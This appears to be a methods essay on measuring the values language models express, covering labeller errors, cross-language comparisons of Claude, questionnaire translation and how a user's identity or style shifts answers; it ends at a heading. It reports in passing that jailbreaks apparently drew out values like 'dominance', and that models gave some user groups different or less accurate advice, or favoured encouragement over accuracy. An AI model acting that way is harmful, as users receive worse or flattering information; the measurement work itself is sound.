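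Labels suggested by a language model can change the labels people choose. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community discussions, including conversations in New York about vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. People adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. Treating these assisted labels as the correct answers also raised the models' measured accuracy, even though the models' own labels were the same. The assisted groups didn't fail checks of basic understanding more often, so inattention is an unlikely explanation.

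Anthropic's six reviewers may have been more careful than paid crowdworkers, and they had instructions to think of their own values. Even so, 98.8% is the rate at which they accepted the model's labels, and agreement would probably be lower if people and the model labelled independently. A better test would have several people label the same conversations without seeing the model's output, then compare the model's agreement with each person to the people's agreement with one another.

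The reviewers also had trouble deciding whose values a text expresses. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, "religious devotion" shapes the words, so it fits the study's definition of an AI value. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether Claude holds that value in any sense. They also found that the labeller recorded "strong support" too often when users asked for persuasive writing, such as social media posts, so some of the 28.2% probably reflects Claude doing a writing task well.

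### Inferring people's values from their chats

When a model infers people's values from their conversations, researchers can compare the results with a separate measure. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people to chat for about a month with Day, a bot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a friend. Day's instructions didn't mention values. The participants also filled in a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covered nineteen values. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same items on that person's behalf.

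The two sets of value scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58. On average, the model gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and was within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. Two people answering at random would give the same answer 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Raw agreement can also be high when the model can't tell people apart. The model's rating for freedom to develop one's own ideas was within one point of the participant's 74.6% of the time, but its weighted kappa was only 0.01 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If nearly everyone rates a value highly, a model can come close by rating it highly for everyone. The participants' own answers to these items were also inconsistent, so the model had little to predict. Across the nineteen values,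 kappa was at most 0.48. The correlation of 0.58 may have a similar weakness, since most people put caring for others above having power over them. Comparing each person's answers with the average participant's profile would show how much of the correlation was specific to the individual.

The same is true of the labels for Claude. Reviewers could agree that "professionalism" fits almost every reply, but that would not be evidence that the label distinguishes one reply from another.

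Many of the errors arose because people hadn't discussed the relevant topic. One participant rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it a 2, explaining that the topic had never come up. After reading this, the participant began to doubt his own answer. A plausible label might make a reviewer doubt their judgment in the same way. For another participant, the model took a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about wealth. Claude may also rarely express some values in conversations because users rarely give it a reason to.

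The questionnaire is also an imperfect standard. One participant realised from the model's explanations that she had misread some items, and five of the twenty preferred the model's chart of their values to their own. The sample was also small and young, and the researchers recruited it through their contacts. Still, the study had an independent measure to compare against, which has no obvious equivalent for Claude because the questionnaires that could serve as one have the problems described in earlier sections.

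### Errors in labels made by models

Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024) had already proposed stricter checks for models that rate text. In *From Traces to Measures*, they argued that such ratings are psychological measurements and need the same tests of reliability and validity as a questionnaire. They adapted 19 questionnaire items about how certain, important and moral an author's attitude seemed, and had GPT-3.5 rate 4,063 tweets on each one. After they dropped items that didn't fit, the three scales had reliabilities between 0.82 and 0.97.

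The validity test had mixed results. Simons and colleagues expected tweets that took a side to score higher than tweets that didn't. Tweets supporting a cause did, but tweets opposing one scored slightly lower than those that took no side. The ratings may have measured enthusiasm more than strength of attitude. *Values in the Wild* used a single prompt for each feature, so it doesn't show how much rewording the prompts would change the frequencies. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) cites a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies, in which a few rewordings of the prompt could make any result statistically significant.

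Labelling errors can also bias a total without being visible in it. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small models label tweets that people had already labelled. If a share π of the tweets is hateful, a labeller will report

reported share = π × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate

One model, Zephyr, missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. Since 43% of the tweets were hateful, the formula gives 0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.43, which matches the true share. If only 10% of the tweets had been hateful, the same error rates would have produced an estimate of 28%. A model that estimates the total accurately in one set of texts may therefore be inaccurate in another. A later section covers how to correct for such errors.

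Kotte also found that all three models erred in the same direction. They labelled between 28% and 44% of the tweets as opposing abortion, when the true figure was 67.5%, and labelled too many as neutral. None of the four prompts he tried fixed this. These models had only 7 billion parameters, so their error rates can't be applied to Claude. But Claude might have its own biases as a labeller, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be biased towards finding behaviour close to its own principles, such as being helpful.

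False alarms matter most for rare values. *Values in the Wild* reports a few values that Anthropic didn't intend, such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 of the 308,210. Anthropic thinks they probably came from jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. That is plausible, since these values appeared in particular kinds of tasks. But a labeller that wrongly reported dominance once in every 10,000 conversations would produce about 30 cases even if Claude never expressed it.

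## The same model in different languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) compares the values that three Claude models express in twenty languages. It reports more warmth in Hindi and Arabic and more rigor in English and Russian. A survey of Indians and Russians would compare different people, whereas each Claude model has the same parameters in every language. But the users differ between languages, and the model that labels the replies may be more accurate in some languages.

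### Labels from 309,815 conversations

The study's team took the 3,307 values that Huang and colleagues extracted in 2025 and grouped them by hand into 339 broader values. The team then drew 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task. The sample is split equally among Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and among the twenty most common languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each pair of model and language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the conversations date from two weeks in May 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, did the labelling.

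The labeller marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. In the 2025 study, the labeller wrote its own list for each conversation, so a missing value could mean that Claude hadn't expressed it or that the labeller had used another word for it. With a fixed list, researchers can count misses and false alarms for every value.

Sampling the languages equally makes them easy to compare, but it gives Dutch as much weight as English in the overall average. The average therefore describes Claude across twenty languages rather than in a typical conversation on Claude.ai.

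Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values. In its simplest form, such a control subtracts what one would expect from the conversation's other features:

adjusted label = label (1 or 0) − share expected for that task, topic and set of user values

Suppose Claude expresses encouragement in 50% of conversations about short stories and 10% of those about contracts. An encouraging reply about a story counts as 0.5, and one about a contract as 0.9. This keeps Claude from looking warm in Hindi merely because people who write in Hindi ask about stories more often.

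The control for user values is less reliable than the other two. A Claude model also labelled these values, so if it misses users' warmth more often in Hindi than in English, the adjustment will be too small in Hindi. The control may also remove some real differences, because a user who gets an encouraging first reply may write more warmly in the next message. Adjusting for that user's warmth would then remove some of Claude's own warmth from the comparison.

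### What the four axes contain

To summarise 339 labels, the team looked for groups of values that tend to appear in the same conversations and turned them into four axes. A conversation's position on an axis is a weighted sum of its labels:

position = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₃₃₉*a*₃₃₉

Here *a* is an adjusted label and *w* is the weight of that value on the axis. On each axis, between 250 and 280 of the values have below-average weights, so relatively few labels determine each position. The table lists some of the most heavily weighted values.

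| Axis | Labels at the first end | Labels at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth–rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Compliance, accommodation |
| Candor–execution | Intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimization |

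The four axes account for about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. If the 339 labels were unrelated and equally variable, any four axes would account for about 4/339, or 1.2%, so the labels have a shared structure. Much of the other 85% is probably noise, since a yes-or-no label on a single conversation is a crude measure. But some of it may be real variation in values, and two languages could differ considerably on a value that has little weight on any of the four axes.

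Some labels have a large weight on two axes. Accommodation contributes to both deference and brevity, and transparency to both rigor and candor. If the labeller found accommodation too often in Arabic, Claude would seem both more deferential and briefer in Arabic. Anthropic reports both leanings, and they may partly come from this one label.

The Decoder adds that only two of the axes have opposite ends. Deferential replies usually showed less caution and warm replies less rigor, but a single conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution. A shift "towards brevity" may therefore mean only that the labeller found less depth.

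### Differences between the three models

Anthropic reports each model's average position in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations.

| Model | Deference–caution | Warmth–rigor | Depth–brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.14 towards deference | 0.17 towards warmth | 0.14 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.09 towards deference | 0.10 towards rigor | 0.08 towards brevity |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.24 towards caution | about 0.07 towards rigor (calculated) | 0.23 towards depth |

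The three models have equal numbers of conversations, so their averages must sum to zero, which puts Opus 4.7 at about 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.07 on the rigor side. That is slightly less than Opus 4.6, although the study describes Opus 4.7 as leaning most towards rigor. The difference is too small to matter much, but the ranking of the two Opus models on this axis is doubtful.

The largest gap is between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution, at 0.38 standard deviations (0.14 + 0.24). If positions follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation would be more deferential than a randomly chosen Opus conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with the variation across conversations. With about 103,000 conversations per model, each average has a standard error of only 0.003,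 so the differences are not due to chance. The main concern is systematic error, which a larger sample would not reduce.

The team considers the results credible partly because they match people's impressions. Users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models, and Anthropic described Sonnet 4.6 as warm at launch. The Decoder objects that agreement with the company's own descriptions isn't an independent check. The users' comments are better evidence, but people who have read that a model is warm may notice its warmth more. A stronger test would have readers compare replies without knowing which model wrote them.

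### More warmth in Hindi, more rigor in Russian

Claude's replies varied most between languages on warmth versus rigor and candor versus execution. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where its replies were polite and playful and affirmed people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude leaned most towards deference in Arabic, caution in English, candor in Dutch and execution in Indonesian.

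These results compare each language with the average over all twenty, so "Claude leans towards caution in English" means that it leans further that way in English than in most other languages. It could still express more deference than caution in English overall. The study had about 15,500 conversations per language, enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.03 standard deviations. No user would notice a gap that small, so a detectable difference between languages may not matter.

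The study gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian. They might come away with different impressions of the plan because Claude framed its assessment differently. The analysis did not test this, since it compared conversations that different people had started for their own reasons. People who write to Claude in Russian may differ from those who write in Hindi in age, profession and what they expect from an assistant, and broad categories for task and topic won't capture all of these differences.

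If Claude does respond differently across languages, uneven training data is one possible cause. Anthropic suggests that training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages may be overrepresented in certain kinds of text, such as professional writing. Anthropic doesn't yet know which of these factors matters, or how much of the variation is desirable.

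### How a labeller can create a difference

A labeller that makes more mistakes in one language can produce a difference between languages even when Claude's replies express a value equally often. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that encouragement is present in 20% of conversations in both English and Hindi, and that the labeller catches 90% of those cases in each language. In English, it wrongly reports encouragement in 2.5% of the conversations that lack it. In Hindi, it does so in 15%, perhaps because it takes routine polite phrases for encouragement. The reported shares are then

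English: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.20

Hindi: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.30

The English figure is correct because the misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. The Hindi figure is 50% higher, entirely because of labelling errors. Controlling for task and topic can't remove this difference, because the labeller makes these errors on every topic.

Researchers who know the error rates can work backwards to the true share:

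true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For Hindi this is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20, and for English (0.20 − 0.025) / (0.90 − 0.025) = 0.20. Epidemiologists use the same correction when an imperfect medical test overstates how common a disease is. The correction requires separate error rates for each language. Applying the English rates to the Hindi conversations would give (0.30 − 0.025) / 0.875 = 0.31, which is still too high.

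Estimating those rates takes a lot of human labelling. If people who read Hindi labelled 100 of the conversations, about 80 would lack encouragement, and the estimated false-alarm rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The corrected share would be uncertain by roughly 8 points in either direction, nearly as much as the difference it is meant to explain. Reducing that uncertainty to 2 points would take about 1,800 labelled conversations for one value in one language. Estimating error rates for the positions on the four axes, or for the few labels that determine them, is more practical.

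An axis averages many labels, which reduces the error if the labels' errors are unrelated. But a labeller that mislabels politeness as encouragement will probably also mislabel it as warmth and positivity, and averaging doesn't cancel errors that point the same way. In the example, the false difference of 10 points is about 0.23 standard deviations of a single label, which is as large as Opus 4.7's lean towards depth.

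The same problem affected measures that used no language model as labeller. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* collected free-text answers in English and Chinese and scored them with lists of positive and negative words. The paper later dropped those results and reported only the numerical ratings, because the English and Chinese lists were different instruments and nobody had checked either against human judgment. A length limit had also cut off 24% to 69% of the answers, depending on the model.

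### The check on translated conversations

The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed the labels manually and tested its method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. Translating a conversation keeps its content constant, so if the labeller finds more warmth in the Hindi version than in the English original, the difference comes from the labeller or the translation, not from Claude.

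The precision of the check depends on how many conversations each language had. Suppose that the positions of the original and the translation correlate at 0.8. The average difference between *n* pairs then has a standard error, in standard deviations, of

√(2 × (1 − 0.8) / *n*)

With 800 pairs in each language, that is about 0.02, which is small enough to detect a labeller bias much smaller than the largest differences between the models. With 100 pairs in each, it is about 0.06, and a bias of 0.1 could easily go undetected.

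Translated conversations are also an imperfect substitute for original ones. Hindi speakers often add the respectful *ji* to a name, which a translator working from English may leave out. A labeller that counts *ji* as warmth would pass the test on translations but still overstate warmth in original Hindi conversations. According to The Decoder, Anthropic doesn't rule out that such biases remain. To find them, people who read Hindi would have to label conversations that took place in Hindi.

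### Questionnaires in several languages

Questionnaires with numerical answers don't require a labeller, but they still have to be translated. In 2026, researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China published *Cultural bias or universal traits?* in *Royal Society Open Science*. According to Digital Trends, they gave the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-statement personality questionnaire, to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. Each chatbot answered thirty times in English and thirty times in Mandarin, and Le Chat also answered in French. The questionnaire measures personality traits, not values, but comparing languages raises the same problems.

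The chatbots described themselves consistently and favourably in every language. On the five-point scale for open-mindedness, ChatGPT-4o's score rose from 4.74 in English to 4.81 in Mandarin, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 4.83 to 4.81. These figures are approximate because press reports disagree about the exact scores. In Mandarin, Gemini described itself as more conscientious and less prone to negative emotion. No chatbot fully matched the survey results from its own country.

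A difference of 0.07 is very small. Twelve of the 60 statements measure open-mindedness, so ChatGPT-4o's answers to them differed by a total of 12 × 0.07 = 0.84 points, less than one step on one statement. A single statement that is slightly easier to agree with in Mandarin could account for it. Repeating the questionnaire thirty times doesn't rule this out, because every run uses the same translation. The researchers could not separate the effect of language from the effects of training data, model design or how the models interpreted the translated statements.

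Digital Trends argues that the agreement with Anthropic's study makes the pattern harder to dismiss. Both studies found that output varies with language, but they measured different qualities in different models, and neither result predicts the other. Zierahn (2026) argues in *Personality Without Persons* that applying human personality frameworks to language models produces misleading descriptions of them. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* notes that, among people, the five traits are reasonably consistent across countries, but the words used for negative emotionality and openness vary between cultures. The chatbots' scores reportedly shifted on three traits, including these two.

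Other studies found larger differences. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compared seven languages with English on 112 psychological subscales and found deviations of 5% to 20.2% on 43 of them. A role-playing prompt, used to reduce refusals, raised the share of usable answers from about 70% to 90% but also shifted the scores by an average of 2% to 3%. The smallest of the 43 deviations are therefore not much larger than the prompt's effect.

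In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones*, GPT-4 answered a short version of the Eysenck personality questionnaire as 829 simulated people, in six languages. On the Lie scale, which measures how flatteringly people present themselves, the average was 0.61 out of 6 in Spanish and between 5.83 and 5.96 in the other five languages. Nearly all of that gap exists because the Spanish version scores the scale in the opposite direction. Reversing the Spanish average gives 6 − 0.61 = 5.39.

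The same study found a difference in psychoticism (a trait associated with being tough-minded and unconventional) that the scoring doesn't explain. The simulated people averaged 2.11 in Slovak and 0.39 in Hebrew. The scale has six yes-or-no questions, so two questions whose Slovak wording encourages a "yes" would be enough to produce this gap. The Slovak scores also varied little between the simulated people, as they would if nearly everyone answered "yes" to the same two questions. The answers to each question would show whether that happened.

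### Language and country prompts

A model may answer a question like someone from a country where people speak the language it is asked in. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different*, describes research in *Nature Human Behaviour* that found more relationship-focused answers in Chinese and more individualistic and analytical ones in English. The pattern resembles differences that psychologists have reported between people in China and the West. But *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025), a critique of such findings, points out that such differences in a model's answers could also come from uneven training data, the structure of the languages or the way the model splits text into tokens.

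Researchers can vary both the language of a question and the nationality a model is told to adopt, which lets them separate the two effects. *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer a ten-item personality questionnaire as an American or a South Korean, in English or Korean. Comparing answers in the two languages for the same nationality gives the effect of language alone. GPT-4 reproduced the known differences between Americans and Koreans on all five traits. But its ratings were too high on average and varied too little, and its answers fitted the expected factors less well than people's answers do.

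Researchers gave ten models 63 items from two international values surveys in eleven languages, with and without stating a culture in the prompt. Both the language and the stated culture changed the answers and could bring them closer to those of people in the corresponding country. Neither overcame the models' general lean towards the values of a small group of countries. A model's answers in Arabic are therefore not a reliable guide to what Arabic speakers value.

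### How bilingual people answer

Bilingual people may also give different answers in each language, which psychologists call *cultural frame switching*. The usual explanation is that a language reminds people of the culture they associate with it. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites research on Chinese–English bilinguals, who had more positive attitudes to mental health issues when they read a scenario in English than when they read it in Chinese. Other researchers expect bilinguals to give consistent answers because personality traits are fairly stable. The two views are compatible if language has more effect on attitudes that depend on social norms than on general traits.

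Survey researchers can use bilinguals to check a translation. They randomly assign each person to one language version, so the two groups should hold the same views on average. If their answers differ, either the translation changed the meaning of a question or the language changed how people responded to it. The same two explanations apply when a model answers differently in two languages. The difference isn't by itself a sign that the model lacks stable values, since many bilingual people would also answer differently in their two languages.

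Amidei, Ferreira De Sá and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, looked for frame switching in GPT-4o with the Eysenck questionnaire. They found weak but statistically significant variation between languages and attributed some of it to the change of language rather than to translation. GPT-4o's answers also varied with which of five English-speaking countries was named, apparently because it drew on national stereotypes. Translation can't explain those shifts, but they show how GPT-4o portrays people from a named country, not how it answers someone who writes in another language.

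Several independent translations would help separate the two causes. If five translators each produce a Mandarin version and the model scores higher on all five than on the English original, a mistake in one version can't explain the result. If the model's scores on the five versions differ from each other as much as they differ from its English score, translation is enough to explain the difference between languages.

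### Testing measurement invariance

To compare the averages of two language groups, survey researchers test whether the questionnaire works the same way in both. They extend the factor model with an *intercept* τᵢ, the expected answer to item *i* from someone at the zero point of the factor *F*:

*x*ᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢ*F* + *e*ᵢ

The tests become stricter at each step:

1. **Same structure.** Researchers fit the model in each language and check that the same items belong to the same factors.
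2. **Equal loadings.** They require each λᵢ to be the same in all languages. If the model still fits about as well, a one-unit increase in the construct changes the answers equally in each language, and correlations with other measures become comparable.
3. **Equal intercepts.** They also require each τᵢ to be the same. Only if the model still fits can they compare averages.

As a rule of thumb, researchers often count a drop of more than 0.01 in a standard fit index as a failure. If one or two items cause the failure, researchers can let those items differ between languages and compare the averages using the rest.

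Suppose an item on helping others has an intercept of 3.0 in English and 3.4 in Hindi, because the Hindi wording describes an ordinary duty. Two people who value helping equally, one answering in English and the other in Hindi, will then give answers that differ by 0.4 on average. The item can have the same loading in both languages and pass the first two tests, so only the test of intercepts would reveal the problem.

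These tests need respondents who differ on the construct being measured. Thirty runs of one chatbot don't meet this requirement because they differ only by chance. A researcher could test many models or many personas instead, but, as with factor analysis, the results would then describe how models differ or how one model portrays different people.

Labelled conversations are more useful here because Claude expresses different values in different conversations. Researchers could derive the axes separately from Hindi and Russian conversations, then calculate the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights. A similarity close to 1 would mean that the same labels tend to occur together in both languages. If the similarity were low, a single warmth–rigor axis would be a poor basis for comparing Claude's values in the two languages.

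The labeller could still be biased even if the similarity were high. If it applied the encouragement label more readily in Hindi, regardless of the conversation's content, the average for encouragement would be higher in Hindi, but the labels could still occur together in much the same pattern. This is equivalent to an unequal intercept, and detecting it requires human labels in both languages.

### Separating Claude's replies from the labelling

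An experiment could measure how much of a language difference comes from Claude's replies. Researchers would give Claude the same requests in English and Hindi. People would translate each reply into the other language, and the labeller would read all four versions. The table shows an invented result.

| Language in which Claude replied | Labelled as warm in the English version | Labelled as warm in the Hindi version |
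|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 28% |
| Hindi | 24% | 32% |

The original replies score 20% in English and 32% in Hindi, a difference of 12 points. Eight of those points come from the labeller or the translation, because the same replies score 8 points higher in Hindi than in English, whichever language Claude wrote them in. The other 4 points come from what Claude wrote. The requests are the same in both languages, so differences between the people who use each language can't affect the result.

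A real difference in the replies may still reflect conversational norms. Praising a plan before criticising it might be polite in one language and sound evasive in another. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may be adapting to such norms. The descriptions of its replies suggest that they differ in more than tone, since correcting details and asking for evidence change what the user learns. But these were the most distinctive behaviours in English and Russian, and Claude may also correct details in Hindi, only less often or less directly.

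The business plan could provide a test. Suppose it leaves out the rent, and many users submit it in Hindi and in Russian. If Claude points out the missing rent and advises against signing the lease equally often in both languages, the extra warmth in Hindi is just a difference in manners. If it mentions the rent in 90% of its Russian replies but only 60% of its Hindi ones, it is putting encouragement ahead of accuracy more often in Hindi. Counting explicit corrections could still be misleading, because a polite hint may be clear to someone used to indirect criticism. It would be better to have Hindi and Russian speakers read the replies, then ask them whether the plan has a problem and what it is.

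## How the user's way of writing changes the answer

People adjust their answers to the person asking. In American surveys, for example, white respondents have tended to voice more liberal views on race to Black interviewers than to white ones. Survey researchers call such differences *interviewer effects*. These effects also make a survey less precise, because everyone who talks to the same interviewer gets the same push. If each interviewer questions *m* people, and ρ is the share of the variance in answers that depends on who asked, the variance of the survey's average grows by a factor of

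1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.02. If 20 interviewers question 50 people each, the factor is 1.98, and the 1,000 interviews are worth about 505 independent ones. If a single interviewer questions all 1,000 people, the factor is 20.98, and the interviews are worth about 48. Researchers couldn't detect the problem from the data, because estimating ρ takes at least two interviewers.

With a chat model, the user takes the interviewer's place, and the user's messages carry signs of their age, region, education and opinions. Suppose someone writing in a regional dialect asks for help with money and mentions that family should always come first. The model might copy the dialect. It might endorse putting family first, although it tells other users to look after themselves. Or it might guess from the dialect that the user is poor and suggest debt counselling. Copying the dialect doesn't change the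 advice, but agreeing with the opinion or guessing the user's income can.

### Real conversations placed before fixed questions

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested whether signs of a user's identity change answers that should be the same for everyone. They used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people chatted with 21 language models and reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics. After each full conversation they added one question, worded the same for every user, such as whether to see a doctor about a two-day headache. Pairing every conversation with every question gave more than four million prompts for each of two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

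For yes-or-no questions, Kearney and colleagues compared the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For salary questions, they used the dollar figure the model gave. They estimated how each group's answers differed from a reference group's, such as men's or white people's, while controlling for the type of conversation and usually for other characteristics. *Sensitivity* is the share of questions on which the difference was statistically significant. *Bias* is a shift in the same direction across all the questions in a field. A model that advises women more often than men to see a doctor for headaches, but less often for coughs, is sensitive to gender but may have no overall bias.

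| Field | Questions | Consistent differences |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 102 | Both models were more likely to send most non-white groups to a doctor than white users, and less likely to send older users than younger ones. |
| Legal information | 100 | Llama 3 was more likely to give women and non-binary users an answer in their favour than men. Qwen3 favoured Black users over white users, and white users over those of mixed ethnicity. |
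| Government benefits | 100 | Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary users that they were eligible than men. |
| Politically charged facts | 132 | Both models leaned towards liberal answers for women, non-binary and Hispanic users, and towards conservative ones for Black and older users. |
| Salary to ask for | 100 | Both models suggested less to non-white and older users. Llama 3 suggested more to women than to men. |

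In some fields, answers to Black and white users differed significantly on more than half of the questions, as did answers to women and men. Chance alone would produce such a difference on about 5%. The two models' biases were similar for politics (a correlation of 0.81) and medicine (0.68) but tended to go in opposite directions for law (−0.52).

Most of these differences are small. The largest salary gap was just over $400 a year. For yes-or-no questions, the biases by gender and ethnicity were around 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would move a probability of 50% to at most about 52.5%. Kearney and colleagues also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small bias has the most effect. The high sensitivity therefore means that many answers shifted a little, not that half were reversed. If a million people asked, a shift of 2.5 percentage points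 would still affect 25,000 of them.

The study is good evidence that earlier conversation shifts a model's answers differently for different groups of users, but weaker evidence that writing style alone does so, because the conversations also differed in content. PRISM had asked people to discuss their values or a controversial topic in two of its three types of conversation, so a user might have argued for gun control just before the question about gun laws. Some users may also have stated their age or religion, as Kearney and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so comparing them with white users is partly a comparison of people from different continents.

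### Changed facts and changed values

Kearney and colleagues chose questions whose answers should not depend on the user, so their results are mostly about accuracy. Gender does not affect eligibility for the benefits in their questions, so if a model gives men and women different answers, at least one group is getting worse information, whatever values the model expresses.

Other questions leave more room for judgment. The political set asks whether bans on assault weapons significantly reduce mass shootings, and whether school vouchers improve students' performance. Researchers disagree about both, so a shift towards "Yes" may reflect how the model weighs disputed evidence. Medical advice also involves deciding when caution justifies the risk of an unnecessary visit. But researchers can't tell from a one-word answer whether the model judged the symptom to be more dangerous or put more weight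 on caution. To find out whether expressed values change with the user, they need full replies in which the model gives its reasons or chooses between competing values.

### One request in two styles

A matched-pair design isolates the effect of style by keeping the content of a request fixed. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 287 requests, each in six varieties of English, including African American English (AAE), Singlish and British English. Each request also had versions in Standard American English and in deliberately formal and informal Standard English. In one request, the user usually buys theatre tickets for a sister, has just learned of a cancelled budget at work, and wants tips. Two versions of this request differ in only three places.

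| Standard American English | African American English |
|---|---|
| my sister, who keeps dragging me to the movies | my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies |
| the budget has been canceled | the budget been canceled |
| Do you have any tips? | Do y'all have any tips? |

Kou and colleagues measured the language of the replies, but the same design works for values. Suppose readers who can't see the requests score each reply from 1 to 7 on how far it puts the user's finances above pleasing the sister. For request *i*, the effect of style is

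*d*ᵢ = average score of replies to the AAE version − average score of replies to the standard version

Two batches of replies to the same version would also differ by chance. If *W* is the variance of the scores within one version and each batch contains *k* replies, the difference between the two batch averages has a variance of 2*W*/*k*. Kou and colleagues collected six replies per version, two from each of three random seeds. With *k* = 6 and an invented *W* of 1, the standard deviation of the difference is √(2/6), or 0.58. A difference of 0.5 on the theatre request alone could easily arise by chance. But if the average difference over all 287 requests were 0.2, its standard error would be about 0.58/√287 = 0.034, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it.

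The average difference can be near zero even when the shifts are large, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Squaring the differences before averaging them prevents this. If style had no effect, the average squared difference would be about 2*W*/*k*, or 0.33. If it were 0.50, the extra 0.17 would come from the change of style, which would typically be moving scores by about √0.17 = 0.41 in either direction. Kearney and colleagues make a similar distinction between sensitivity and bias.

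Even a clear difference between the two versions may have little to do with dialect, since any small rewording can change a model's answer. Researchers can check this by comparing two Standard English versions that differ in about as many words as the AAE and Standard English versions do. They can also test Kou and colleagues' informal version. If it shifted the scores as much as AAE did, informality would be enough to explain the result.

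Researchers also need to run both versions during the same period. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a team that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July 2024. The traits the models associated with the candidates shifted over time. If researchers ran the standard versions in July and the AAE versions in September, they could mistake such a shift for an effect of dialect.

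### Copying the user's style

People who talk to each other tend to become more alike in their wording and sentence length, which linguists call *convergence*. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) tested whether models do the same. They took written dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, and had sixteen Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models take over one speaker's lines from the sixth turn onwards. They compared each model's line with the original speaker's line and with a random line from the same collection. For length, the similarity between two turns of *a* and *b* words is

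1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

A 30-word reply to a 10-word message, for example, scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5.

Across 48 combinations of 16 models and three collections, the models matched the length of the previous turn better than random lines did in 39, and better than the human speakers did in 30. They also reused more of the previous speaker's words than the human speakers did in 38. Models with instruction tuning generally matched the previous speaker less closely than models without it.

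Some of this apparent copying comes from a model's own habits. The largest Llama model without instruction tuning used few quantifiers, such as "some" or "many", whether or not the previous speaker had used any. Only 27% of the previous turns contained one, so a model that avoids them will often match the previous speaker. Blevins and colleagues also doubt that models match a speaker's style for the social reasons people do. They suspect that models learn to continue a text in a consistent style because many training documents have a single author.

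Dialect is different from length and word choice. Kou and colleagues measured it with a convergence ratio:

convergence ratio = difference in dialect features between the replies / difference in dialect features between the requests

A ratio of 1 means that replies to the two versions differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that they don't differ at all. Words copied from the request don't count. Across five deployed chatbots, the ratio was at most 0.009 for African American English (AAE) and 0.053 for informal English. It was higher for British spelling (0.089 to 0.207) and Nigerian Pidgin (0.116 to 0.502). The ratio for AAE probably isn't low because the models can't write it, at least in the case of open models. When asked to write in AAE, OLMo-2-7B used its features at 57% of the rate in authentic text.

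Similar replies can also hide differences in training. Kou and colleagues examined ten families of open models, focusing on a training step based on preferred and rejected replies. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, they found that this step favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAE or Singlish in all ten families. They chose this analysis after registering their plans, and the planned version gave a clear result for only two families.

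None of these measures covers advice. A model could answer everyone in Standard English and still recommend different things to different users. It could also copy a user's slang or cheerful tone without changing its advice, but a labeller may still record "warmth" for the cheerful answer.

### Agreeing with an opinion the user has voiced

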